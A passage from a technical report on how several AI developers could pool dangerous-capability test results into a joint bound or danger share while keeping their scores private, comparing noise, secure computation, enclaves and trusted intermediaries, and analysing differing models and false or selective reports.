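If only a few results are this sensitive, a developer doesn't need to add heavy noise to all of them. *Cross-silo Federated Learning with Record-level Personalized Differential Privacy* (2024) describes a method that lets each person choose ε for their own records and tracks how much privacy each record has used. A developer could similarly set ε = 0.1 for tasks that involve unfixed flaws and ε = 1 for the rest. It would have to choose each task's ε before running the test. If it gave extra protection only to the attacks that worked, anyone who learned a task's ε would also learn the result.

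## Combining reports without noise: secure computation and trusted intermediaries

The developers needed so much noise because the coordinator read each of their messages separately. If the coordinator could learn only the combined answer, the developers would not have to disguise their individual reports. This can be done with cryptography, special hardware, or an outside body that all six companies trust.

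### Adding up masked reports

Secure aggregation gives a coordinator the sum of several messages without letting it read any individual message. A quantile is not a sum, but Humbert and colleagues point out that developers can encode their reports in a form that can be summed. Each developer writes a list of 100 numbers, one for each score bin, with a 1 in the bin that contains its report and 0 everywhere else.

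In the running example without noise, the six developers' 178th smallest results were 79, 82, 76, 80, 77 and 78. The sum of their lists has a 1 in each of bins 76, 77, 78, 79, 80 and 82. Counting up from the lowest bin, the coordinator reaches the fifth report in bin 80, so the bound is 80, as before.

To hide the separate lists, each pair of developers agrees on a secret random number for every bin. One developer adds it to its own entry and the other subtracts it. In an example with just three developers, A, B and C, only C has a 1 in bin 80. The arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, so 999 plus 1 is 0.

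- A and B share the number 412, A and C share 735, and B and C share 268.
- A sends 0 + 412 + 735 = 1,147, which wraps to 147.
- B sends 0 − 412 + 268 = −144, which wraps to 856.
- C sends 1 − 735 − 268 = −1,002, which wraps to 998.

The three messages add up to 2,001, which wraps to 1, the correct total. Each secret number is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. Any single message looks like a random number between 0 and 999.

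In practice, each pair of developers would agree on one secret key in advance and generate its masks from that. Each developer then sends one message. The masks must be new for every exchange, because if a developer reused them, subtracting its old message from its new one would show how its report had changed. If a developer drops out halfway, the masks no longer cancel and the total is meaningless, but six developers can easily start again.

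The developers don't have to trust the coordinator with their reports. Even if it conspired with four of them, it would learn only the sum of the other two developers' lists. The developers could also publish all the masked lists, so anyone could check the addition.

The weak point is the sum, because with 100 bins and only six reports, few reports will share a bin. The coordinator therefore sees nearly every value, only without the company names. Anyone who already suspects which company is ahead will guess who reported 82.

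A danger share doesn't have this problem. Each developer masks a single number, its count of results above 90, and the coordinator learns that the total is 36. The coordinator can then publish the exact share, 3.0%, without learning how many of the 36 results came from each developer.

### Whether shuffling reduces the noise

A shuffler is a service that collects messages, removes the senders' names and passes the messages on in random order. The coordinator would have six reports without names, which is the same information it gets from adding up the lists. Humbert and colleagues write that either technique reduces ε by a factor of about √m, so the developers could add less noise for the same privacy. With six developers, that factor is about 2.4, so the correction at ε = 1 would fall from 22 ranks to about 9. The private quantile-of-quantiles method might then give a usable bound.

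*Hiding Among the Clones* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2020) gives the detailed formulas. Suppose every sender randomises its message at level ε₀, and an observer tries to tell which of two datasets one sender, the target, holds. Each other sender has a chance of at least e^−ε₀ of producing a "clone", a message drawn from the same distribution as the target's would be if it held one of those two datasets. Thousands of senders produce many clones, which help hide the target's message. A developer in a group of six has only five other senders, who at ε₀ = 1 may produce an average of only 1.8 clones, and none 10% of the time.

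The theorem applies only if

ε₀ ≤ ln(n / (16 ln(2/δ))),

where n is the number of senders and δ is a small probability with which the privacy guarantee may fail. Six developers cannot meet this condition. Even at δ = 1, which would guarantee nothing, the right-hand side is ln(6/11.1), or −0.61, and ε₀ cannot be negative. With a δ of one in a million and ε₀ = 1, the theorem needs about 630 developers, and it would then lower ε only from 1 to 0.67.

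Failing the condition doesn't prove that shuffling is useless for six developers, but a direct calculation for randomised response is also discouraging. Suppose five developers' true answers are all "no". At ε = 1, all six messages will be "no" 15.3% of the time if the sixth developer's true answer is "no", and 5.6% of the time if it is "yes". Shuffling then hides nothing, because the observer knows what everyone sent. The developers could claim the full reduction, from ε = 1 to about 0.41, only if they let the guarantee fail with a probability of nearly 7%. Feldman and colleagues also give numerical evidence that the benefit disappears when δ is too small for the number of senders.

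A second mismatch would remain even with more developers. The theorem assumes that ε₀ protects a sender's entire input, whereas Humbert and colleagues' private method protects one result out of 200. Two developers with very different models could send reports from ranges that hardly overlap, so neither report would help hide the other. A later review of these proofs, *Decomposition-Based Optimal Bounds for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (2025), likewise describes each sender's report as hidden by those of the other n − 1 senders. Six developers should therefore not rely on the √m claim to reduce their noise.

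### Computing only the ranked value

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate an agreed function of their private data while learning nothing except the answer and what follows from it. Aggarwal, Mishra and Pinkas (2004), in *Secure Computation of the kth-Ranked Element*, designed a version for quantiles. In one of their examples, two health insurers want to find the median life expectancy of all their insured smokers without showing each other their records.

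When there are three or more parties, they run a binary search on their combined data without revealing their separate counts. After each guess, a secure computation adds up how many results each party has below and above it, and reveals only whether the target is lower than, higher than or equal to the guess.

In the running example, the target is the 1,081st smallest of the 1,200 results. The guesses would be 51, 76, 89, 83 and 80, and the replies would be higher, higher, lower, lower and equal. These replies reveal nothing beyond the final answer, because anyone who knows the answer is 80 can work out all five.

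The developers get the exact pooled bound, without added noise or the error from taking a quantile of quantiles, but with 100 bins they need up to seven rounds, each with its own secure computation. The protocols that Aggarwal and colleagues suggest for this step tolerate cheating by fewer than a third of the parties, which means only one of six developers. Extra checks can stop a developer from contradicting itself, for example by reporting 150 results below 51 and then 140 below 76. No protocol can stop a developer from refusing to take part, entering false results from the start or leaving early.

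*Secure Computation of the kth-Ranked Element in a Star Network* (2019) covers the case where each party holds one number and communicates only with a central server. It is meant for companies that want to compare a performance figure with those of their peers. The six developers could each enter their 178th smallest result and learn only that the fifth smallest of the six is 80, so nobody would see the other five reports. The computation takes two or four rounds, depending on the version, after a one-time exchange of keys.

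To keep to one message, the developers could use two servers. Each developer would split its report into two random-looking numbers and send one to each server. A report of 80, for example, could become 517 and 563, which add up to 80 modulo 1,000. The servers would then compute the ranking jointly, in as many rounds as needed. The developers would have to trust the servers not to combine the two numbers.

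### Secure chips

A secure enclave is an area of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The chip can issue a signed statement identifying the program running inside. The developers would check that statement, encrypt their results so that only the enclave could read them, and send them once. The program would sort all 1,200 results and release only the 1,081st smallest.

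The developers would again get the exact pooled bound, but they would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever checked the program. A serious flaw in the chip could expose every result.

At least one pilot has used an enclave to evaluate an AI model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe this 2024 proof of concept by Trask and colleagues, which only ran benchmarks. The evaluator could see the model's architecture but not its weights, the numbers that training produces. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that enclaves still need all parties to be online at the same time. They expect that privacy tools of this kind must become more efficient at large computations and easier to operate before anyone can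 rely on them at scale.

Those limits matter much less for a joint bound, because sorting 1,200 numbers takes a fraction of a second, while running a leading model inside an enclave is a huge computation. Six companies could also arrange to be online together a few times a year.

### A trusted body, and secrets on both sides

In the simplest arrangement, the developers send their results to an outside body that calculates the bound. This requires no cryptography or noise, and each developer needs to submit only once. If the developers also send transcripts, the body can grade every answer the same way. Of the options, this arrangement is the closest to current practice, since METR handled confidential material from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its pilot exercise in early 2026.

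An outside evaluator may also have secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne call it a mutual privacy problem when each side needs something the other wants to keep private. For instance, the evaluator may need details of the model's training, while the developer may want to watch the evaluator to check that it follows the agreed rules. Watching could also reveal the test questions to the developer.

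They argue that outside evaluation can't be fully effective until it protects both sides. A developer that sees the questions might train later models on them, and one that knows how the evaluator measures success might improve the score without changing the underlying ability. They compare this with Volkswagen's cars, which detected emissions tests from clues such as steering-wheel position.

Current practice mostly protects the developer. Evaluators usually reach a model through the developer's own servers and have to trust the company not to record their questions. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

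Bucknall and colleagues consider two objections:

- Outsiders can't judge the quality of a secret evaluation. They suggest that an accreditation body could vouch for the evaluators, and that less sensitive tests could be more open.
- Developers can help evaluators whose methods they know. After an early audit of one of its models, Anthropic staff said they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get most of this benefit from better access to the model, and that rediscovering what the developer already knows may be a fair price for independence.

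The second reply is weaker because evaluators often have only days to test a model and may not have time to rediscover much.

For a joint bound, the scores are easier to protect than the test questions. Each developer needs only one number that depends on its rivals' scores, and secure computation can supply that number without revealing the scores. It doesn't protect the questions. All six developers have to run the same test, so either all six hold the questions or an outside body holds them and runs the test itself. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know, but they warn that developers may be reluctant to give up that much control.

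A body that works with several developers could also unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use, including non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically, supervised reading rooms and logs of who opened which file. The risk depends on how much the developers send. Staff who have read thousands of transcripts may pick up a developer's elicitation methods, which they couldn't learn from only six numbers.

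The table compares the main options for the running example. It leaves out any exchange of keys beforehand.

| Method | What each developer must trust | What others see besides the published figure | Figure produced | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked lists of bins | At least one other developer to keep its masks secret | All six reports, without names | Quantile of quantiles | 1 |
| Masked counts above 90 | The same | Nothing | Exact danger share | 1 |
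| Secure ranking of all results | No more than one developer to cheat | Nothing | Exact pooled bound | Up to 7 |
| Two servers | The servers not to combine their halves | Nothing | Quantile of quantiles | 1 |
| Secure chip | The manufacturer and the program | Nothing | Exact pooled bound | 1 |
| Trusted body | The body and its staff | Everything the developers send | Exact pooled bound | 1 |

Computing the exact pooled bound instead of a quantile of quantiles improves accuracy only slightly. A bigger advantage of secure ranking and secure chips is that nobody sees the individual reports.

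### Companies that have pooled their losses

Companies have already used secure computation to pool figures that they wouldn't show one another. SCRAM, a platform from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), combines confidential data on cyber attacks and what they cost. Its first exercise, in 2020, had six firms according to *Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, and seven according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. Either number is close to the size of the group in the running example. The exercise covered 50 security incidents at large companies with an average of 50,000 employees.

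The firms encrypted their data, and the platform did the calculations without decrypting it. Each firm then used its own secret key to help decrypt only the result. The firms learned that three kinds of security failure had each cost the group more than $1 million. One was communication through unauthorised network ports, which every firm said it had blocked.

A later exercise by Reynolds and colleagues involved 25 firms, all members of one industry group for sharing security information. The results were built from sums, and some used the same method as the lists of bins above. Each firm marked which of five cost bands an incident fell into, from $1,000–$5,000 up to more than $5 million, and the platform added up the marks. The researchers never saw an individual record, so they couldn't clean the data in the usual way, and they accept some imprecision in their loss estimates in exchange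 for privacy.

SCRAM shows that a small group of companies will pool embarrassing figures if the cryptography is good enough. AI developers may be harder to persuade, because a capability score can reveal a competitive lead, while a past security incident mostly reveals a weakness. Even with SCRAM, many firms wanted to see the first results before contributing, according to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*.

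### What the answer gives away

Secure computation hides everything except what the parties can infer from the answer and their own data, and six known companies can infer a lot.

The danger share of 3.0% represents 36 results above 90. The developer with 12 of these can subtract its own count and learn that its five rivals have 24 in total, an average of 4.8 each. If five developers shared their counts with each other, they could calculate the sixth's exactly.

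The quantile of quantiles can reveal a single rival's report even without collusion. The developer that reported 82 sees a published bound of 80. Since the bound is the fifth smallest of six reports, the highest of the other five must be exactly 80, so the developer learns that it is ahead and by how much. With the pooled bound, a developer with 20 results above 80 would learn only that the other five have at most 99 such results in total.

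Without noise, a combined figure can reveal one company's results when that company joins or leaves. Suppose five developers publish a danger share of 2.4% in spring, and the share becomes 3.0% after a sixth joins in summer. Anyone who knows that each developer holds 200 results can calculate that the number of dangerous results rose from 24 of 1,000 to 36 of 1,200, so the newcomer had 12. This calculation is exact only if the other developers' results stay the same, so retesting with newer models would make it less accurate.

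Publishing whole percentages would help, because the figures would then be 2% and 3%, and the newcomer's count could be anywhere from 6 to 26. The group could also admit companies two at a time, so that outsiders could calculate only the newcomers' combined count. But each newcomer could still subtract its own count to get the other's.

SCRAM had this problem. In an MIT master's thesis, Magrefty (2024) used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to show that the platform's published totals revealed sensitive information about individual participants. Magrefty judged existing privacy methods inadequate for such small groups and proposed two alternatives. One breaks each whole number into yes-or-no questions and randomises the answers, and the other groups similar values and publishes only a summary of each group. In *Beyond Cryptography*, Pence looked for a substitute for differential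 privacy because SCRAM had few contributors and its users could tolerate little noise.

The developers could still add noise, and with secure aggregation they would need less of it. Each of the six would otherwise have to add enough noise to protect its own message, but secure aggregation lets each add a small part, so that only the total has the full amount. For result-level privacy at ε = 1, this reduces the noise in the danger share from 0.3 percentage points to 0.12. If the developers want to hide their whole scores and ask only how many of the six average above 60, the noise falls from 39 percentage points to about 24, which is still more than the 17 points that one developer in six represents.

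## When developers' models and tests differ

The 90.03% coverage of the quantile of quantiles depends on every result, including the new one, being an independent draw from the same distribution. Humbert and colleagues require this only of the scores, so developers could run different tasks if their scores followed the same distribution, but AI developers will rarely meet even that condition.

The table gives some of the invented results behind the six averages in the running example. The last column shows how much of each developer's data is at or below the pooled bound of 80.

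| Developer's average | Results above 70 | Above 80 | Above 90 | Share at or below 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 22 | 8 | 2 | 96% |
| 52 | 31 | 11 | 3 | 94.5% |
| 55 | 40 | 15 | 5 | 92.5% |
| 61 | 48 | 19 | 6 | 90.5% |
| 64 | 65 | 28 | 8 | 86% |
| 70 | 82 | 38 | 12 | 81% |
| All six | 288 | 119 | 36 | 90% |

The bound is right for the group as a whole, but the leading developer exceeds it almost twice as often as readers would expect from the headline figure.

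### How AI tests break the assumption

The most obvious problem is that some models are stronger than others. In *CT0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 solved 29.2% of a set of hacking tasks, while Kolibri-1, a small open model running in the same agent software, solved 5.3%. Leading developers' models are closer in ability. Claude Mythos Preview finished the 32-step network attack in six of ten attempts, and AISI found that GPT-5.5 finished it in three. That gap could be due to chance.

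Longer or more varied tests won't average such differences away. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 23 tasks in total. A single underlying factor explained 95% of the variation in scores, so a model that was ahead on one task was usually ahead on most others.

Elicitation can matter as much as the model. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) compares six ways of running the same DeepSeek model as an agent on the 41 ExploitBench vulnerabilities. The model completed an average of 3.1 to 5.6 attack steps, depending on the setup. Two developers with identical models could therefore report very different results.

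Scores also depend heavily on how long a model may work, measured in tokens (fragments of words). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than published tests usually allow. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but by only 0.3 points on a software engineering test. Letting models submit more than one answer added 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. On 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

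*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) provides some evidence the other way. It reports that most of the set-up choices it examined had little effect on success rates, and that the choice of benchmark mattered most. One model ran out of tokens on 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, yet a much larger budget barely helped it. This may be compatible with the results of McFadyen and colleagues, who found that newer models make better use of large budgets. If so, differences in set-up will matter more as models improve.

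Developers also run different versions of the same test. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google both used an early variant of the Virology Capabilities Test, with slightly different questions from the final one. Grading software can introduce much larger differences. One benchmark that Berriche and colleagues audited cut off a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 put a line break in its reasoning before reaching an answer, so the software recorded blanks. Fixing this raised its score by 85.9 points. Most effects were far smaller. For example, changing how the software extracted answers typically moved a score by 1.3 points, though by nearly 80 in the worst case.

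If six developers all ran the same 200 tasks, their results would not be independent, even if their models were equally good and their set-ups identical. A task that is hard for one model is often hard for the others, and a mistake in the answer key penalises every model that gets the question right. Berriche and colleagues found 1,140 questions on which most models' answers differed from the key. An automated checker examined 998 of these and confirmed that the key was wrong on 238.

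In the extreme case, all six models would get the same mark on every task. Each developer would then send the same 178th smallest result, and the average coverage for a fresh task would fall from 90.03% to 178/201, or 88.6%. The six developers would also have only 200 independent results instead of 1,200, so any one bound could be further from its target. They could avoid most of both problems by each drawing a separate random sample of tasks from one large pool.

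Finally, the fresh result may come from a newer model than any in the data. AISI tested a later checkpoint (a saved stage of training) of Mythos Preview on the network attack than the one it had first received. The later checkpoint was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks, although it had the same model name.

### How much coverage the differences can cost

Humbert and colleagues prove a limit on how much coverage can fall when developers differ. The published bound misses a fresh result when at least k of the m reports lie below that result. If the developers are alike, each report has the same chance of lying below the fresh result, so the number that do is distributed like the number of heads in m tosses of one coin. If the developers differ, it is distributed like the number of heads when m coins, each with its own bias, are tossed once. Coverage can fall by at most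 the distance between these two distributions.

If two developers' reports each have a 50% chance of lying below the fresh result, the chances that zero, one or two of them do are 25%, 50% and 25%. If the individual chances are instead 10% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but the chances of the three counts become 9%, 82% and 9%. The distance between these two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. Here it is 32 percentage points, the difference in the probability that exactly one report lies below the fresh result.

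In symbols, let S be the fresh result and p_j(S) the chance that developer j's report is at or below it. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − E[ d_TV( PoisBin(p₁(S), …, p_m(S)), Bin(m, p̃(S̃)) ) ].

PoisBin is the Poisson-binomial distribution, which describes the count when the m coins differ, and Bin is the binomial distribution, which describes the count when they are identical. The tildes mark a hypothetical group of identical developers used for comparison. d_TV is the total-variation distance just described, and E averages it over all possible results. If the real developers are also identical, the distance is zero and the original guarantee holds.

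A formula from Ehm (1991), which Humbert and colleagues quote, shows what drives the distance. When the single coin's bias p̄ equals the average of the m chances, the distance is at most

[m/(m + 1)] × [1 − p̄^(m+1) − (1 − p̄)^(m+1)] × V / [p̄(1 − p̄)],

where V is the variance of the m chances. In the two-developer example, V is 0.16 and the formula gives exactly 0.32.

This is a worst-case limit, and differences between the developers can instead raise coverage. Suppose the coordinator publishes the larger of the two reports. The bound then misses only when both reports are below the fresh result, and the chance of that falls from 25% to 9% when the developers differ.

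The same thing happens in the running example. If results are spread evenly within each ten-point range, the 178th smallest results run from 70 for the weakest developer to 87 for the strongest. The fifth smallest report comes from the second-best developer and is about 83, which covers about 92% of all results. The theorem guarantees less than 80% for the same data, because about a fifth of fresh results fall between the lowest and highest reports, where the developers' chances differ most. The developers also could not calculate their own guarantee from six messages, because the formula depends on each developer's whole distribution.

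### One developer far ahead

Coverage does fall when the leader pulls well clear of the rest. Suppose five developers' results fall at or below the bound 90% of the time and the sixth's never do. For a result from a randomly chosen developer, coverage is

(5 × 90% + 0%) / 6 = 75%.

The probability is zero for a result from the sixth developer, so anyone who read "90%" as a statement about every leading model would be wrong about the most dangerous one.

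The quantile of quantiles produces almost exactly this outcome. If five developers are alike and all the sixth's results are higher, the sixth's report is always the largest. The coordinator publishes the fifth smallest report, so the sixth developer's report does not affect the bound. The bound then covers about 91% of the other five developers' results and 76% of all six developers' results.

Pooling works much better on the same data. The 1,081st smallest result would be the sixth developer's 81st smallest, so the bound would cover all results from the other five developers and about 40% of the sixth's. Overall coverage would still be 90%, but a coverage guarantee for the sixth developer alone would fail badly.

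Joining the exchange is much more useful when the six developers differ, because no company can then learn the industry's position from its own results. But the one-number method loses its guarantee in that case. If the developers were alike, each could find almost the same bound from its own data, and could make it as steady as the pooled bound by running more tests.

### Repairs, and what they require

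Each available repair relies on a different assumption linking the sources of data to the new case. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) points out that without such a link, no informative prediction range can generally guarantee its coverage, even with a single source.

**A mixture of developers.** The group can define the fresh result as coming from one of the six developers, chosen with known probabilities. Each developer's new result must then resemble that developer's own past results, but the developers can differ from one another. *FedCF* (Srinivasan, Vadlamani and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Lu and co-authors proposed in 2023. With N results from K developers, the coordinator takes the result at rank (N + K)(1 − α), rounded up. In the running example, that is 1,206 × 0.9 = 1,085.4, so the coordinator takes the 1,086th smallest result instead of the 1,081st.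 Coverage is then between 90% and 90.5% if there are no ties.

Each developer has to send all its results or a sketch of them, and a sketch loosens the guarantee slightly. The noisy table of counts described earlier would also work. Secure ranking could find the 1,086th result without exposing anyone's data, but it needs several rounds.

Someone also has to choose the probabilities, which Wen and colleagues treat as part of the goal. They could be equal or reflect population or policy, and the choice affects the bound. If half of all use involves the leading developer's model and the other five share the rest equally, the bound of 80 covers only 86% of results, and the group would have to publish about 84 to cover 90%.

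**Reweighting.** If developers ran different mixes of tasks, the coordinator can give more weight to the under-represented kinds. Suppose a developer ran 150 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, but the bound is meant for an equal mix. Each easy result gets a weight of 2/3 and each hard one a weight of 2. This makes the estimate less precise. The effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), is 40,000/267, so the 200 weighted results give about as much precision as 150 unweighted ones. Each developer would have to send a separate sketch for each kind of task.

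This correction is exact only if the true difference in task mix is known. It also assumes that a given task produces the same spread of results at every developer, which is false when developers test models of different strength. The assumption is reasonable for hospitals applying one shared diagnostic model to different patients.

The 2026 multi-agent method from Vejling and colleagues estimates the weights when nobody knows them. To set a bound for one participant, the group trains classifiers to tell that participant's inputs from everyone else's. An input that looks as if it could have come from that participant gets a high weight. In the one-round version, each participant then sends one weighted quantile, along with the total weight of all its results and the total weight of those above the quantile. But the group must first train the classifiers together, which takes many rounds.

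Vejling and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets, with 11 participants who each held 100 results for setting the bound. The target was 90%. The plain quantile of quantiles reached it on only one dataset and fell to 84.2% on the worst, a dataset on concrete strength. The full method reached 90% on all nine, but it needs new messages for every prediction. The one-round version reached 90% on three and never fell below 88%.

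These results probably would not carry over to AI developers, because the participants shared one prediction model and differed only in their inputs, whereas developers have different models. *Federated Conditional Conformal Prediction via Generative Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) allows for broader differences, but its participants have to train a shared generative model by exchanging updates, which again takes far more than one message.

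**Separate guarantees for groups.** A mixture guarantee can miss the target within some groups of cases. Wen and colleagues aim to reach it within every group. The groups must be fixed in advance, and each developer sends a sketch for each one. Groups that don't overlap, such as web attacks and reverse engineering, can have separate bounds. Overlapping groups must first be split into pieces, and three groups can produce seven pieces. If the groups were the developers themselves, separate bounds would reveal the scores that the companies want to hide.

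A single bound can cover every developer with only one message from each. Each developer sends its 181st smallest result, and the coordinator publishes the largest of these values. A developer's own 181st smallest result is a valid 90% bound for its next result, and the published bound is never lower. The guarantee therefore holds for each developer separately, however much they differ.

In the running example, this bound would be about 88 instead of 80. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes the same drawback in general terms, which is that a range wide enough for the most variable source is usually too wide for the others. Publishing the largest report also reveals the leader's result, and the noise needed to hide it at ε = 1 would cause the same trouble as before.

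| Repair | What has to be true | What each developer sends |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of developers | The fresh result comes from one of the six, with known probabilities | All its results, or a sketch |
| Reweighting | A given task produces the same spread of results everywhere, and the task mixes are known | A sketch for each kind of task |
| Multi-agent method, one-round version | The same, but with the weights estimated accurately | One quantile and two totals, after joint training |
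| Separate bound for each task type | The types are fixed in advance, with a known mixture of developers in each | A sketch for each type |
| Largest of the six reports | Each developer's new results resemble its own past ones | One result |

The danger share doesn't need any of these corrections if the developers present it as a fact about tests already run. The statement that 36 of 1,200 results were above 90 is true whether or not the six models are alike. The share requires an assumption only when someone uses it to predict new results.

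### What common test rules would achieve

The developers could remove many of the differences before anyone calculates a bound. Berriche and colleagues built common test software that fixes nine settings, including how prompts are worded, how long an answer can be, and how the software extracts answers and handles invalid ones. Under these settings, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. Any joint figure calculated from the original scores would have mixed differences in ability with differences in software.

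For tests of agents, the rules would also have to cover tools, the number of attempts and the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range and reporting how scores change with the budget. A single low limit can mislead. AISI caps its standard hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, but says the cap understates what the models can do. Models run out of tokens first on the longest tasks. No model AISI tested could complete the 32-step network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

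A low cap also makes developers' scores more alike, because the strongest models tend to gain most from a larger budget. That would bring the data closer to the theorem's assumptions but hide the ability that matters most. The group could instead run every task at both a low and a high budget and publish a bound for each.

The models would still be unequal under common rules, so the developers would also need a mixture target or the largest-report rule. But the remaining differences would mostly reflect ability, which the exchange is supposed to measure. The rules would help only if the developers followed them honestly.

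### How long a bound lasts

Reweighting old results cannot show how a stronger future model will score. Suppose new models score five points higher than the old ones on every task. The bound of 80 then covers only results that were previously 75 or lower, and coverage in the running example falls from 90% to about 83%. If scores rise by ten points, coverage falls to 76%.

How soon that happens is hard to predict. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. The 4.7-month estimate came three months later, and newer models then improved faster than even that implied. A group that had set an expiry date from the eight-month estimate would have kept its bound for too long.

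A bound can also go out of date without a new model. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated attacks and found that performance rose as the models used more computing power, with no sign of levelling off. As computing gets cheaper, users can get better performance from the same model than its developer did during testing.

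The developers should publish the model versions, test dates and token budgets with every bound, and check the bound whenever a member has a new model. For example, each could run its latest model on 50 new tasks, 300 in all, and send a masked count of the results above the old bound of 80. If that bound still covered 90% of results, they would expect about 30 above it, and the chance of seeing 40 or more would be less than 5%. If scores had risen by five points, they would expect about 51, and the check would catch the change about 96% of the time. If the check found a change, the group could withdraw the bound and rerun the full exchange.

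## False or selective reports and how to check them

Common test rules help only if developers follow them and report what they found. A developer that wants to change the joint figure can do so in several ways, some of which do not involve reporting a false number.

Developers have an obvious incentive to report low scores. A low score may keep regulators away, delay safeguards that the group has tied to a threshold, or hide a lead. The strongest developer has the most to gain and risks little, because under-reporting can lower the joint bound but never raise it.

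Developers have less obvious reasons to overstate their scores, but one with a weak model might do so to hasten rules that would mostly constrain its stronger rivals. A developer with a strong model might want a high bound so that its model looks ordinary. Individual reports stay secret, so no developer could use an inflated one to impress investors.

Testing weakly is easier than lying and much easier to defend. A developer could set a low token budget, or stop improving its prompts once the score looks low enough, and then report the result truthfully. It could also leave out its strongest model. If the exchange covered only released models, Anthropic could have left out Model 2, its most capable model in mid-July 2026, without breaking any rule.

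### How far one false report moves the figure

The quantile of quantiles limits how far one developer can move the published bound. If the coordinator publishes the k-th smallest report, and one developer changes its report to any value while the other five stay the same, the new bound cannot fall below the honest (k − 1)-th smallest report or rise above the honest (k + 1)-th.

In the running example with unequal developers, the honest reports are about 70, 75, 78, 79, 83 and 87, and the coordinator publishes the fifth smallest, 83. If the strongest developer reports 1 instead of 87, the published figure falls to 79. If the weakest reports 100 instead of 70, the figure rises to 87. The strongest developer could also lower the figure to 79 without lying, by submitting an older model that scored about the same as the fourth-best developer's model.

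The table compares this with the other joint figures, calculated from the same invented data. In each case, the one developer that can do the most damage lies as much as it can.

| Joint figure | Honest value | Lowest value one liar can cause | Highest value one liar can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth smallest of the 178th results | 83 | 79 | 87 |
| Largest of the 181st results | 88 | 85 | 100 |
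| Pooled 90% bound | 80 | 77 | 100 |
| Danger share | 3.0% | 2.0% | 19.5% |

Pooling is more vulnerable to exaggeration than the one-number method. Each developer supplies a sixth of the pooled results, and a 90% bound leaves only a tenth of them above it, so one developer can raise the bound to 100 by reporting only scores of 100.

If the coordinator publishes the largest report as the bound, the strongest developer can lower the bound to the second-largest report by under-reporting. Here that would lower it by only three points. But if all of that developer's results were higher than everyone else's, the false bound would cover none of them, whereas an honest bound would have covered 90%.

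When the developers are alike, one developer that lies has little effect on average coverage. Coverage falls from 90.0% to 89.7% if that developer always reports the bottom of the scale, and rises to 91.1% if it always reports the top.

Two liars are more dangerous, because if both report 100, the fifth smallest report is 100. The coordinator could instead take the third smallest of the developers' 182nd results, which gives almost the same coverage when developers are alike. Raising the bound to the top of the scale would then take four liars, and lowering it to the bottom would take three. With the unequal developers, though, that bound is only 79 when everyone reports honestly, which covers about 89% of results.

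### Lying behind the noise

Result-level noise gives a dishonest developer an excuse for a small lie. Suppose the strongest developer has 12 results above 90 and sends a count of 9. At ε = 1, Laplace noise has a 2.5% chance of lowering a count by three or more, so an auditor who later found all 12 could suspect a lie but not prove one. A count of 0 would be much stronger evidence of a lie, because honest noise would lower the count by 12 or more only about three times in a million.

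Developer-level noise can hide a complete lie. At ε = 1, an honest developer whose true answer is "yes" will send "no" 26.9% of the time. If the true answer were "yes" in five exchanges in a row, an honest developer would have only a 0.14% chance of sending "no" every time, but someone would have to know the true answers to notice the lie.

Noise can also increase the effect of a false report. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) compares two kinds of cheating. In a group of n participants, m who lie about their data but then add noise as the rules require can shift an average by about m/n, with or without privacy. If they instead ignore the rules and choose their messages directly, they can shift it by about m/(εn), because the coordinator scales up every message, including the false ones, to correct for the noise.

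With six developers at ε = 1, the correction for randomised response multiplies each message by 2.16. A developer whose true answer is "yes" but who always sends "no" lowers the estimate by an average of 1.6 developers, or 26 percentage points. If it instead lied about its answer but randomised that answer as the protocol requires, the average drop would be one developer, or 17 points. At ε = 0.1, always sending "no" lowers the estimate by an average of 10.5 developers, which is more than the six in the group.

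The problem grows with the number of possible answers. Cheu and colleagues show that when each participant holds one of d values and the coordinator wants the whole distribution, manipulation can shift it by about m√d/(εn), ignoring constants and logarithms. For 100 score bins at ε = 1, that is about ten times the shift the same participants could cause by only lying about their data. Cheu and colleagues also show that no one-round local method can give a useful answer once the share of dishonest participants reaches roughly ε/√d. That threshold is 10% here, and one dishonest developer in six is 17%. The constants are too loose to settle what happens in a group of six, but the formula gives no reason to think such a group is safe.

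An attacker can also account for the randomness when planning an attack. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) describes attacks on methods that rank items by popularity and shows how to calculate how many false messages are needed for a chosen chance of success.

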